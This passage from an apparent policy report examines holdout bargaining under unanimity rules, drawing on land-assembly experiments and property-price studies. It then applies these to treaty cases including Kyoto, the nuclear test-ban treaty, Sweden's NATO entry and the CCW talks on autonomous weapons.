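In *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, Swope, Wielgus and colleagues (2011) tested directly whether sellers earn more by bargaining last. Volunteers bargained for money in groups of one buyer and two sellers. Some buyers dealt with both sellers at once, and others with one after the other. Some contracts took effect only if both sellers agreed, and others were final as soon as one seller agreed. Everyone knew what the deal was worth, and delay cost nothing.

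Theory predicts that the second seller will earn more when sales are final, and the first when they are contingent, according to the working paper on the same experiment by Swope, Schmitt and colleagues (2010). The prediction for contingent sales differs from Miceli and Segerson's equal prices. The first seller's predicted advantage likely arises because the price agreed with that seller comes out of what the buyer and the second seller have left to split. Each extra dollar for the first seller then costs the buyer and the second seller 50 cents each, so the buyer has less reason to resist.

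The results contradicted the prediction for final sales. The sellers' earnings differed only in the sessions with final sales, where the first seller earned more. Most sellers in the sequential sessions also preferred to go first. One possible reason is that a final sale pays the first seller whatever happens next, while the second earns nothing if the talks break down. Talks had longer delays and broke down more often when sales were final. Exposure therefore caused the delays and breakdowns that theory expects, but the last seller didn't earn more from it. This is a small test of the theory, since a buyer with only two sellers has made just one purchase when he meets the last one.

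In *Holdout*, Collins and Isaac (2012) studied groups of one buyer and four sellers and found that holding out could reliably destroy large gains from trade. Contingent contracts helped the groups reach agreement but didn't leave buyers significantly better off. Miceli and Segerson's model predicts that such contracts will help groups agree, but also that the buyer will get a larger share. The results fit Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's model better, since in it conditional offers make agreement possible without determining how the gains are divided.

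The chat records may help explain why buyers didn't gain. Each negotiation lasted up to twelve minutes, and participants could message one another. Collins and Isaac's online appendix (2012) reports that sellers sent about eight more messages per negotiation planning a joint strategy when contracts were contingent. Most of these messages were about the order in which the sellers would commit, especially who would sell last. Collins and Isaac suggest that sellers were more willing to act together because contingent contracts let them split the earnings more equally. This is at most a partial explanation, because the number of such messages had no measurable effect on what the buyer earned.

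The number of sellers also matters. In *The holdout problem and urban sprawl*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2011) compared groups with one to four sellers and found that the buyer earned less as the number rose. Making delay costly reduced holding out, but it also left buyers and sellers with less money. Competition among sellers worked better. In a version where the buyer needed only two of three sellers, all 64 groups reached a deal, taking fewer than two rounds on average.

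### Buyers who offer too little

Buyers, as well as sellers, hold out for a larger share. Winn and McCarter (2016), in *Who's Holding Out?*, had 150 students bargain over pairs of plots. Each seller privately valued her plot at between 50 and 100 points, and the buyer privately valued the pair at between 100 and 250. The buyer made both sellers private take-it-or-leave-it offers at the same time, and neither sale counted unless both accepted, so the buyer couldn't be stuck with only one plot. Bargaining lasted up to five rounds, and each failed round reduced everyone's earnings by 5 percent. Neither seller came last, so the experiment measures the losses a veto causes when the order of agreement plays no part.

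In the published version, the groups lost 18.8 percent of the available surplus on average. The working paper, which has slightly different totals, attributes most of the loss to delay and more of the responsibility to buyers than to sellers. Buyers' opening offers averaged about 59 points, when the most profitable offer would have been 75, and 60 percent of their final offers were still below the most profitable amount. Sellers turned down an offer above their own value in only 23 percent of cases.

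These two percentages are hard to compare because they define holding out differently. A buyer counts as holding out if he offers less than a formula recommends, and the formula assumes that there is only one round and that sellers accept anything above their value. A seller counts as holding out only if she refuses an offer that would have been profitable for her. If the buyer offers less than her plot is worth to her, her refusal counts as honest even if she would have refused a better offer too, so the sellers' percentage misses some strategic sellers. The experiment still shows that a deal can stall even when no seller is holding out, and a party that complains of a holdout may have offered too little.

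Winn and McCarter then gave buyers a power of compulsory purchase, and the loss was about the same, at 19.4 percent. Delay almost disappeared, but when a buyer forced a sale, both sides could spend money to influence the price, as in a court case. The predicted spending was 5 points each, but they spent about 16 each on average. Some buyers also forced sales of land that was worth more to its owners than to them.

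Giving the buyer a substitute reduced the loss more than compulsion did. When he could turn to a third owner, whose land was worth 80 percent as much to him as the original pair of plots, the loss fell to 10.1 percent. The original sellers refused profitable offers in about 7 percent of cases, down from 23 percent. Although the substitute was worse, they knew the buyer could accept it.

### What property records show

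Sellers in laboratory experiments have known each other for a few minutes and have perhaps twenty dollars at stake. Economists have also looked for holdout power in the prices of real land. If nothing stopped developers from combining plots, they would keep doing so until a plot sold to be combined with others cost no more than a similar plot sold by itself. A lasting price gap suggests that something is stopping them.

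*From Today's City to Tomorrow's City* (Brooks and Lutz, 2016) found that in Los Angeles County, plots that buyers combined with neighboring plots sold for 15 to 40 percent more than plots where buyers tore down the building soon after the sale. In both cases the buyer was presumably paying for the land, not the house. Cunningham (2013) estimated a premium of 18 percent in Seattle.

These figures don't show that the last owner did better, because they are averages over all the owners in an assembly and include only completed sales. Zoning is another possible cause of the gap, as the American Economic Association's summary of the Los Angeles study notes, since rules against dense building also make large sites scarce.

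The size of the plots is better evidence of bargaining power. In Los Angeles, owners of small plots got more per square foot than owners of large plots in the same assembly, although small plots are normally worth less per square foot. Cunningham found the same pattern in Seattle. An owner with a twentieth of a site can double her price and raise the total cost by only about 5 percent, so she can demand a high price per square foot without threatening the project, while an owner with half of the site can't.

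Fu, McMillen and Somerville (2002), in *Land assembly*, examined more than 700 sales in Hong Kong. The last plot in an assembly sold at a premium, while plots that a developer would later combine with others sold at a discount. The queue model predicts both results. Buyers who expect to pay heavily for the last plot can offer less for the earlier ones, so part of the last owner's gain comes from her neighbors.

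Evidence from the Belgian region of Flanders gives weaker support. In *Hold out in land assembly for residential development*, Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts (2021) matched building permits for apartment blocks to land sales. Plots with a building on them sold for about 17 percent more when they were part of an assembly, and the last plot sold in an assembly brought roughly another 9 percent. The 9 percent estimate has a margin of error running from about zero to 18 percent, and they could not distinguish it from zero when they compared plots within smaller neighborhoods. Empty plots carried no assembly premium. They tended to lie farther from town centers, in areas with more open land, where a developer who met a stubborn owner could more easily buy elsewhere.

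A 9 percent premium isn't directly comparable to the model's prices of 30 and 60, because the model is about shares of the surplus and property records contain only prices. If combining the plots adds little to their value, half of the surplus might be only a few percent of the price.

In most of the Flemish assemblies, the developer bought every plot on the same day, so no owner was the last to sell. Only 285 projects had sales on different dates. Some same-day sales may have happened because neighboring plots had the same owner, but they are also what one would expect if developers refuse to risk a holdout by the last owner.

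### When waiting is worth it

A state that carries out its side of a treaty early is in much the same position as the buyer of land. In the three-state treaty, each state gains 10 if all three join. Suppose this is a benefit of 16 less a cost of 6 for dismantling some equipment. If two states sign but dismantle nothing until the third has signed, each would pay the third at most 10 to join, or 20 in total, as before. If they dismantle first and the third then refuses, each is 6 worse off than if it had never negotiated, and would pay up to 16 to rescue the treaty.

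The third state could then ask for 32. With its own gain of 10, it would have 42, more than the treaty's entire surplus of 30. The other two would each end up 6 worse off than with no treaty, but they would still be right to pay, because refusing would leave them no better off. If they foresaw this, they would not dismantle first, just as the buyer never starts when the owners value their plots at 40, so the third state would have no exposed partners to charge.

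Waiting is also risky. A party gains from it only if the others sign first, can't replace it or manage without it, and don't give up before it states its terms. The sellers who preferred to go first in Swope and colleagues' experiment may have thought these risks too high.

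## When does a holdout sink the deal instead of taking a larger share?

Paying a holdout redistributes the surplus without destroying it. In the three-state treaty, the third state might take 20 from the other two, but the treaty would still take effect. Standard bargaining theory predicts prompt agreement under any voting rule if everyone knows what the deal is worth to everyone else and delay only wastes money. Deals can fail when parties hide what the agreement is worth to them, commit themselves to a position before the talks, or wait for the others to sign first.

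### Hidden values

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Only each member knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes, and the members' values are independent. They prove that, under very mild conditions, the probability of an efficient yes falls to zero as the number of members grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that a yes would be efficient.

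Suppose each of two states would gain 10 or lose 4 from a treaty, with equal probability. They agree to adopt it if their reported gains exceed their reported losses, and any state that gains compensates one that loses for its full reported loss. A state that gains 10 could pretend to lose 4 and collect compensation. If it is honest, it keeps 10 when the other state also gains and 6 when the other loses, for an average of 8. If it lies, it gets 14 when the other state gains, but when the other loses, the treaty fails and it gets nothing. Lying therefore brings an average of 7, which is less than it would get by being honest.

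With three states, the same lie makes the treaty fail only if both other states lose from it, which happens a quarter of the time. Lying brings 10.5 on average, compared with 7 for honesty. In a very large group, lying brings about 14 and honesty about 6, because one state's report almost never changes the outcome. But if every state that gains claims to lose, nobody is left to pay the compensation, and the treaty fails.

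*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) gives a general explanation. Those who gain from a deal understate their gains, and those who lose exaggerate their losses. Only the fear of killing the deal restrains them, and that fear fades as the group grows. The paper cites American oil fields, whose owners generally agree that they would do better to run each field as a single unit. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60 percent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent in Texas were still not fully unified.

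The theorem is about what happens as groups become large, so it doesn't show that a treaty among five states will fail. It also requires members' values to be independent. Earlier economists had shown that if those values are even slightly correlated, offering each member bets on what the others will report can be enough to draw out the truth. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that anyone could design such bets for a large group. They extend the theorem to groups whose members know a lot about their neighbors but little about everyone else, provided the bargaining treats all members alike. Governments negotiating a treaty are few, know each other by name and spy on each other, so the theorem probably applies to them only weakly.

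The more parties a deal needs, the less likely they are all to accept, even when nobody lies, as with Shavell's landowners. If each party independently has the same 95 percent chance of accepting, ten parties all accept about 60 percent of the time, and 44 parties about 10 percent. Better offers can raise these odds, but in the example with hidden gains and losses, more generous compensation would also make lying more profitable.

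Kominers and Weyl (2011), in *Concordance Among Holdouts*, conclude that assembling land from many owners requires some coercion. They would guarantee each owner at least the best estimate of his plot's value based on other people's information, whatever price he names. An honest holdout could still lose under this rule if nobody else can detect his attachment to his home.

Hidden values can also cause a deal to fail in a group of three. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, analyze a proposer who can make up to two offers to two other players. Suppose she has 100 to divide. Without a deal, each of the others gets either 10 or 40, with equal probability, and only he knows which. She could always pay both of them 40 and keep 20, so there is always a deal that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be without one. If her first offer fails,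 the talks collapse 20 percent of the time. Otherwise she makes a final offer.

When the proposer needs both votes, a player whose disagreement payoff is 10 has a reason to refuse her first offer, because refusing suggests that his payoff is 40 and brings him a better second offer. With these numbers, her best opening is to offer one player 40 and the other 22. The second player accepts only if his disagreement payoff is 10, and the talks end without a deal 30 percent of the time. When she needs only one vote, a player who refuses seems to require a larger offer, and she can turn to the other. She then gets a deal immediately by giving one player 8 and the other nothing, which leaves both worse off than if the talks had failed.

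A player with a disagreement payoff of 10 accepts 22 under unanimity only because he is certain the other player will accept. His own yes then completes the deal, so nobody can use what it reveals against him. If the other player might refuse, he would want 40. Completing the deal therefore lowers the amount he will accept, unlike in the land queue, where the buyer has already paid for the earlier plots. Piazolo and Vanberg find that breakdown is more likely under unanimity, except in a very narrow range of cases where talks almost always collapse after one failed offer.

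### Tied hands

Precommitment, a tactic the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1956, can also sink a deal. In one of his examples, which Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) quote in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, a government makes public statements to stir up an opinion at home "that permits no concessions to be made". In another, a government sends a delegate authorized to accept only certain terms and lets the other side see the delegate's instructions.

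The political scientist Robert Putnam pointed out in 1988 that a leader who rallies voters behind a position may be unable to persuade them to accept a compromise later. In an earlier version of their work, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) quote his warning that this can hamper ratification. A leader's earlier campaign could therefore sink a deal even if he later wants to sign it.

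In the 2024 model, three or more players divide a fixed sum. At the start of each round, every player announces the smallest share it will accept. Each announcement binds with some probability, independently of the others and for that round only. An announcement may fail to bind because events give a government an excuse to retreat. For example, a state might base its position in climate talks on its low emissions per person, then learn they are higher than it thought. Once everyone knows which announcements bind, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, and all players vote. If the proposal fails, a new round begins, and the delay makes any later deal worth less.

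Suppose the three states in the treaty example must divide their surplus of 30, each round of delay reduces the surplus's value by 10 percent, and each announcement binds half the time. In one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no state can do better by changing only its own, each state demands about 13.6. If two of these demands bind, they leave only 2.7 for the third state, which refuses because waiting is worth about 8.2 to it. So the states agree only when at least two announcements fail to bind, which happens half the time. One state then gets 13.6 and the others get 8.2 each. On average, delay destroys about 9 percent of the surplus.

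No state gains by softening its demand. If one other state's demand of 13.6 also binds, a softer demand would have to be as low as 8.2 to allow a deal. The state can get as much by waiting for the next round, and softening would give up its chance of 13.6. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that under unanimity an equilibrium with this kind of delay always exists, for any number of players.

The states could avoid delay if each demanded 10, but this isn't stable when announced demands bind only half the time. A state whose demand doesn't bind will accept 9, because the next round is worth 10 percent less. The proposer normally keeps the 1 that this frees, but another state could try to capture it by demanding 11. If that state's demand binds, it loses 1 when both of the other demands also bind, which happens a quarter of the time. It gains 1 when at least one of them doesn't bind and it isn't the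 proposer, which happens half the time, so it does better on average by demanding 11.

Demands of 10 are stable only if announcements bind at least 63 percent of the time, because a bet on someone else's failure is then a poor one. With n players, the threshold is

((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1))

Below it, every equilibrium of the type Miettinen and Vanberg study involves wasteful delay. The table shows how the problem grows with the number of players. The last two columns describe the toughest equilibrium when announcements bind half the time and each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 10 percent.

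| Players | How often announcements must bind for a prompt deal to be stable | Chance of a deal in each round | Share of the surplus left after delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 82% | 19% | 70% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 10% |

More reliable announcements make a prompt deal possible but don't guarantee it. If three states' announcements bind 80 percent of the time, in one equilibrium the states all demand 10 and agree immediately. In another, they all demand about 20, which wastes 46 percent of the surplus.

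The delay disappears if the group needs the consent of all but one of its members, because the proposer can then leave out whoever demands the most. Players therefore have a reason to undercut one another's demands until nobody asks for more than waiting is worth. Buchanan and Tullock draw decision costs as a smooth curve, but here nearly all the benefit comes from no longer requiring the last consent.

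A prompt deal can still be unfair. If the three-state treaty needed only two consents, the proposer would keep 21 and give one partner 9 and the other nothing. Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge that their model leaves out the harm a group may do to members it overrules. They still think governments might accept an all-but-one rule more readily than the European Union's existing majority rules, which can overrule many members at once. According to a survey of diplomatic sources they cite, only six member states wanted to use those rules more widely.

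Treaty drafters can set a similar threshold for entry into force. Like any weaker voting rule, though, it won't help where success technically requires everyone to take part.

Miettinen and Vanberg also suggest meeting more often, because an announcement then has less time to fail before the next vote and a player has less reason to gamble on someone else's announcement failing. If the gap between rounds is short enough, a prompt deal is always an equilibrium. The toughest equilibrium still exists, however, and its expected payoffs approach zero as the gap shrinks. The suggestion also depends on governments being able to renew their public commitments as often as they meet, which seems doubtful for a position that took months of campaigning to build.

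### Waiting to be last

A deal can stall without any public commitment if parties expect better terms for signing later. In Miceli and Segerson's example with prices of 30 and 60, the first owner to sell gains 10 and the second gains 40. Even if each round of delay cut an owner's gain by 10 percent, she would do better to wait up to 13 rounds to sell second than to sell first today. If both owners wait to sell second, neither sells.

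*Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information* (Cai, 2000) studies one player who must reach agreement with each of several others, one at a time, through binding cash offers. Even though everyone knows what the deal is worth, long delays can occur if the players are patient enough. These delays lengthen quickly as the number of players rises, and with many players, the talks may never end.

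Wasteful delay can still occur when the central player can move back and forth between the others and play them off against one another. *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* (Cai, 2003) lets the order of agreement emerge from the bargaining, and some of the equilibria still involve such delay. The longest possible delay grows roughly with the square of the number of players, so doubling the number of players makes it about four times as long. These delays are possible outcomes, not forecasts, because the model has several equilibria and not all of them need be so slow.

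Patience has opposite effects in different models. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, it helps players because they lose less from delay and their toughest demands become milder. In Cai's model, patience is what lets players keep everyone waiting.

### When a veto prevents a premature deal

Delay is wasteful only if the deal won't be worth more later. In Eraslan and Merlo's *Majority Rule in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, the sum to be divided changes at random from round to round, so waiting may lead to a larger sum. The players wait exactly as long as is worthwhile under unanimity, but they may agree too soon under any weaker rule.

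In an experiment by Agranov and colleagues, a group of three starts with $24. If the group doesn't agree, there is a 20 percent chance that the game ends and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, the next round's sum is $24 or $48, with equal probability. A group that always waits for the $48 gets $32 on average, or $10.67 each, so it should turn down the $24.

Under majority rule, however, the proposer can buy one member's vote for $10.67 and keep $13.33, more than she would expect from waiting. That member accepts because he might be left out of a later deal, and the third member gets nothing. Under unanimity, she would have to pay each of the others $10.67 and keep only $2.67, so she waits. Since nobody can be left out, all three members want to agree when the total is most valuable.

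The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When the $24 could double, groups that needed unanimity passed it up in 80 percent of rounds, and groups that needed a majority did so in 54 percent. When it could rise to $96, the figures were 95 and 73 percent, although theory predicts that both kinds of group will always wait.

Waiting meant that more of the unanimity groups had their game end before they agreed. In an earlier version of the paper, Agranov and colleagues report that groups earned about the same under the two rules when the sum could double, $26.13 under unanimity and $26.50 under majority rule. When it could quadruple, unanimity groups earned $56.25 on average and majority groups $47.13. In these games, a single no vote caused 77 percent of the unanimity groups' rejections of proposals to divide the $24, and that vote usually benefited the other members.

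Under unanimity the students almost always split the money equally, so their vetoes didn't bring anyone a larger share. This may be because they had identical roles. *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?* (Eraslan and Merlo, 2017) shows that when players would bring different amounts of surplus to a deal, unanimity can produce less equal shares than majority rule.

These findings are compatible with Miettinen and Vanberg's. In both theories the players know what the deal is worth to everyone. But Eraslan and Merlo's players can't precommit, and they bargain over a sum that may grow, so they all want to agree when the total is largest. A player who can precommit may accept a smaller expected total for a chance at a bigger share, and if the sum can only shrink, the time this takes is wasted. Piazolo and Vanberg's players also bargain over a fixed sum, but their disagreement payoffs are secret,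 so a refusal that wastes time can still be profitable.

Communication may also matter. Miller and Vanberg's students couldn't talk, and they delayed more under unanimity. Agranov and colleagues let their students chat before each proposal, and they cite another experiment in which discussion before the proposals eliminated the wasteful delays that unanimity otherwise caused. Government negotiators can talk freely too, but unlike the students, they have secrets to keep and voters to answer to. None of these studies combines a growing surplus with private values or binding public demands, so they don't show whether a veto would still improve the timing of a deal under those conditions.

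## What have holdouts obtained in treaty talks that needed their consent?

Governments have more to trade than volunteers in a bargaining experiment. A state whose signature the others need can ask for changes to the treaty, but also for fighter aircraft or easier terms in a separate trade negotiation. In four well-known cases, the holdouts' gains ranged from almost nothing to a $23 billion arms sale, and included the removal of a single verb.

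### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. Under Article 25, it could enter into force only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrialized states that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Well over a hundred states could help meet the 55-state requirement, so it gave nobody much leverage. But after one large emitter left, the emissions requirement gave leverage to the large emitters that remained.

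The United States had produced 36.1 percent of those emissions, and when President George W. Bush's administration rejected the protocol in March 2001, the remaining states accounted for 63.9 percent. Russia's share was 17.4 percent, so the others could reach only 46.5 percent without it. Japan, with 8.5 percent, was nearly as important. If Japan had been the only other state to stay out, the rest would have had 55.4 percent, and losing one more small emitter would have kept the treaty from taking effect. Japan ratified in June 2002 and Canada in December, which left Russia as the last required party.

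Russia had made its first demand a year earlier, over how much of the carbon absorbed by its managed forests it could count toward its target. The protocol's rules let countries count some of this carbon, up to a national cap. In July 2001 negotiators in Bonn set Russia's cap at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia asked for more, and in Marrakesh that November the other parties raised the cap to 33 million.

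The extra allowance was worth less than its size suggests, because Russia already had far more allowances than it needed. Its target was to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen by about a third since the collapse of the Soviet economy. The United States, which would probably have been the largest buyer, had also just left the market. At an illustrative price of $5 a tonne, the extra 56 million or so tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would have brought in about $280 million a year.

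Russia's second demand concerned trade rather than the climate. It wanted to join the WTO, and for that it needed terms with the European Union, the protocol's main supporter. The EU had pressed Russia to raise the low domestic gas prices that helped Russian industry and to end Gazprom's monopoly on gas exports. In a May 2004 deal, Russia agreed to roughly double its industrial gas price by 2010, and Gazprom kept its monopoly. President Vladimir Putin said the same day that the EU had met Russia halfway and that Russia would now move faster toward ratifying Kyoto. Parliament approved the protocol in October 2004, and it entered into force in February 2005.

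The Russian vote came about three and a half years after the American withdrawal. Russia waited much longer for its reward, WTO membership. It joined only in August 2012, partly because Georgia, already a member, withheld its own consent until late 2011.

Russia's position as the last required party explains much of this. It could meet its target without doing anything, so the treaty would hardly have left it worse off, and it based its WTO demand on what the EU could give rather than on any harm from joining. Some of the opposition in Russia was sincere. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that the protocol would stifle Russian growth, and the Russian Academy of Sciences advised that it lacked a scientific basis. The American withdrawal had also reduced what Russia could expect to earn from selling allowances, which made ratification less valuable. Nobody can say how much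 of the trade deal the EU gave in return for ratification, since it also wanted a deal for its own exporters and might have accepted similar terms anyway.

### The test-ban treaty's list of 44

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states it names have ratified it, and ratification by other states cannot replace any of the 44. The named states are those that took part in the last stage of the negotiations and had nuclear power plants or research reactors.

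Thirty-five of them have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which reduced the count from 36.

These nine states want different things, and several want something that another of the nine would have to do. In 1996 India asked the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. It also objected to the list, which made the treaty depend on India after India had said it would not sign. China, Russia and Britain had insisted on including India. Pakistan has long tied its position to India's, and Egypt wants Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia presented its withdrawal as a return to equal footing with the United States. The US obstacle is the Senate, which must approve ratification by a two-thirds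 vote and voted 51 to 48 against it in October 1999. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect very small explosions and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing.

None of the nine has obtained much in exchange for ratifying, because none has offered to ratify on terms that anyone could meet. In 2008, India gained an exemption from international rules that had barred it from most nuclear trade, without signing the treaty. In return it promised, among other things, to continue its voluntary halt to testing.

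The number of missing states helps explain why nobody has tried harder to buy a signature. A payment to one of the nine is wasted unless the other eight also ratify, and all nine are much less likely to accept than any one of them, as with Shavell's landowners. Where two rivals among the nine are each waiting for the other, paying one also does little to persuade the other.

The world already has much of what the treaty promised, even though the treaty is not in force. Only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations is already running. The main thing missing is the power to send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion, which requires the treaty to be in force. The surplus left to bargain over is therefore smaller than it was in 1996.

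After thirty years, sincere objection looks like the better explanation here. Most of the nine think a legal ban would take away their military options while a rival kept its own. The clause is therefore a warning to anyone who drafts a list of required states, because it gave a veto to governments that had not asked for one and did not want the treaty.

### Sweden's entry to NATO

Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty requires NATO's members to agree unanimously before inviting another state to join, and each member must then approve the accession. Sweden and Finland applied in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early October, 28 of the 30 members had ratified both applications, and only Turkey and Hungary had not.

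Turkey asked Sweden to act against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that has fought the Turkish state since the 1980s, and to stop supporting the PKK's Syrian allies. It wanted Sweden to extradite people Turkey accused of terrorism and to lift the limits it had imposed on arms exports after Turkey's 2019 offensive in Syria. Turkey also wanted F-16 fighter aircraft from the United States, which it had been trying to buy since 2021, and in July 2023 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan linked Sweden's entry to Turkey's stalled application to join the European Union. Hungary's demands were vaguer. Its politicians mostly complained that Swedish politicians had insulted Hungarian democracy.

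In a memorandum of June 2022, Sweden and Finland promised Turkey not to support the Syrian Kurdish groups, to handle extradition requests quickly and not to embargo arms exports to Turkey. Sweden began approving those exports that autumn. It amended its constitution to allow laws restricting groups involved in terrorism, and in June 2023 it made taking part in a terrorist organization a crime. In July 2023 it promised to support Turkey's EU bid. Turkey got less on extradition, because Swedish courts decide such cases and blocked the best-known request, for the journalist Bülent Keneş.

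Turkey's largest gain was US permission to buy F-16s. Leading members of Congress would not let the sale proceed until Turkey approved Sweden's NATO membership, and Turkey was reluctant to approve it until the sale was safe. Either side would have taken a risk by acting long before the other, so they acted almost together. The Turkish parliament voted on January 23, 2024, and three days later the US government formally notified Congress of the sale, for which Turkey would pay up to $23 billion.

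Hungary was now the only NATO member that had not ratified Sweden's entry, although its government had said it would not be the last. In February 2024 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, hosted his Swedish counterpart in Budapest, and Hungary agreed to buy four Swedish Gripen fighters to add to the 14 it leased. Hungary's parliament approved Sweden's entry three days later. Sweden joined on March 7, 2024, nearly 22 months after it applied.

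In the land queue model, the last owner gets the largest share, but Hungary, the last state to consent, seems to have got much less than Turkey, which consented just before it. Part of the reason may be that Turkey wanted something specific that the United States could grant, whereas no concession would obviously have settled Hungary's grievance. Hungary may also have faced pressure as the only state still refusing, which the model's landowners don't face.

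Turkey's complaint about the PKK was sincere and predated Sweden's application to join NATO. Turkey also approved Finland's application in March 2023 while still holding up Sweden's, which suggests that it didn't refuse merely because it could. But Sweden's membership would not have deprived Turkey of any fighter aircraft, so the demand for F-16s makes sense only as Turkey using its veto to get something unrelated. The United States, a third party, agreed to the demand because it also wanted Sweden to join.

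### The AI weapons talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans or limits particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Since 2014, they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

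Every party had to consent, but few wanted to refuse. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said about a dozen states opposed a binding treaty, including the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Opposition from the United States and Russia, both major arms producers, mattered most. On the first day of the November conference, Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported for Reuters that both looked set to oppose negotiations.

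They had already used their leverage on an expert report in September. A group of government experts had worked for three years, including 30 days of formal meetings, on a list of elements for a possible agreement. Most countries backed the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, two diplomatic sources told Le Poidevin. The group adopted a report on September 5. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, while the draft covered all international law.

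The experts kept a description of the weapons and a statement that obeying the law requires human control and judgment. A few days later, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

Both countries gave their reasons at that meeting, which prepared for the November conference. According to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the Russian delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that Russia sees no "convincing arguments" for new prohibitions or restrictions. He added that such weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide how humans control them. In its opening statement, also in the United Nations transcripts, Russia said that humanitarian concerns used to justify new bans were "very often invented" and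 that consensus protects a balance between such concerns and national defense.

The American delegate was warmer, praising the report as a collective success and asking for more time to work out how existing law applies, with a mandate of several years and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The statement neither accepted nor ruled out a treaty. In private the American position seems to have been firmer. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that it had hardened over six months and that Washington now wanted something closer to guidelines, and at least six countries had received formal American requests for support.

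India and Turkey also raised objections. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatizing new technology. According to another of the United Nations transcripts, Turkey said at the expert session that the group's work should not serve as a step toward a binding instrument.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the opening of the November conference over a dispute about observers' rights. Two years earlier, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024), Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, and the parties had to meet informally.

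Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties negotiate a protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. The article gives this sequence of texts.

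| Time | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a plain protocol, then a partly binding instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one without that presumption |
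| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

Løvold describes both the United States and Russia gradually weakening the text during the week, but mentions only Russia in the last step. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This resembles Schelling's delegate who can agree only to certain terms, though here the other side had to trust Russia's account of its instructions.

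The final decision gives the expert group until the end of 2028 to produce an instrument. The parties will choose by consensus between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework, but only after they have a draft. The two countries therefore kept their veto over binding rules and gave up very little. The majority gained a broader task for the experts, who previously had to formulate "elements of an instrument" and now have to produce the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward", as JURIST reports, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

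In September, Austria said that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing, and Panama questioned whether a group that repeated ten years of discussion was worth its cost. Either could have blocked the November decision, but neither did. The expert group's mandate had run out, so a refusal would have left the majority with no talks in the CCW, which Russia could accept more easily than they could. Every state had the same veto, but a veto is of little use to a state that wants the rules to change. By the end of 2028 the talks will have lasted about fourteen years.

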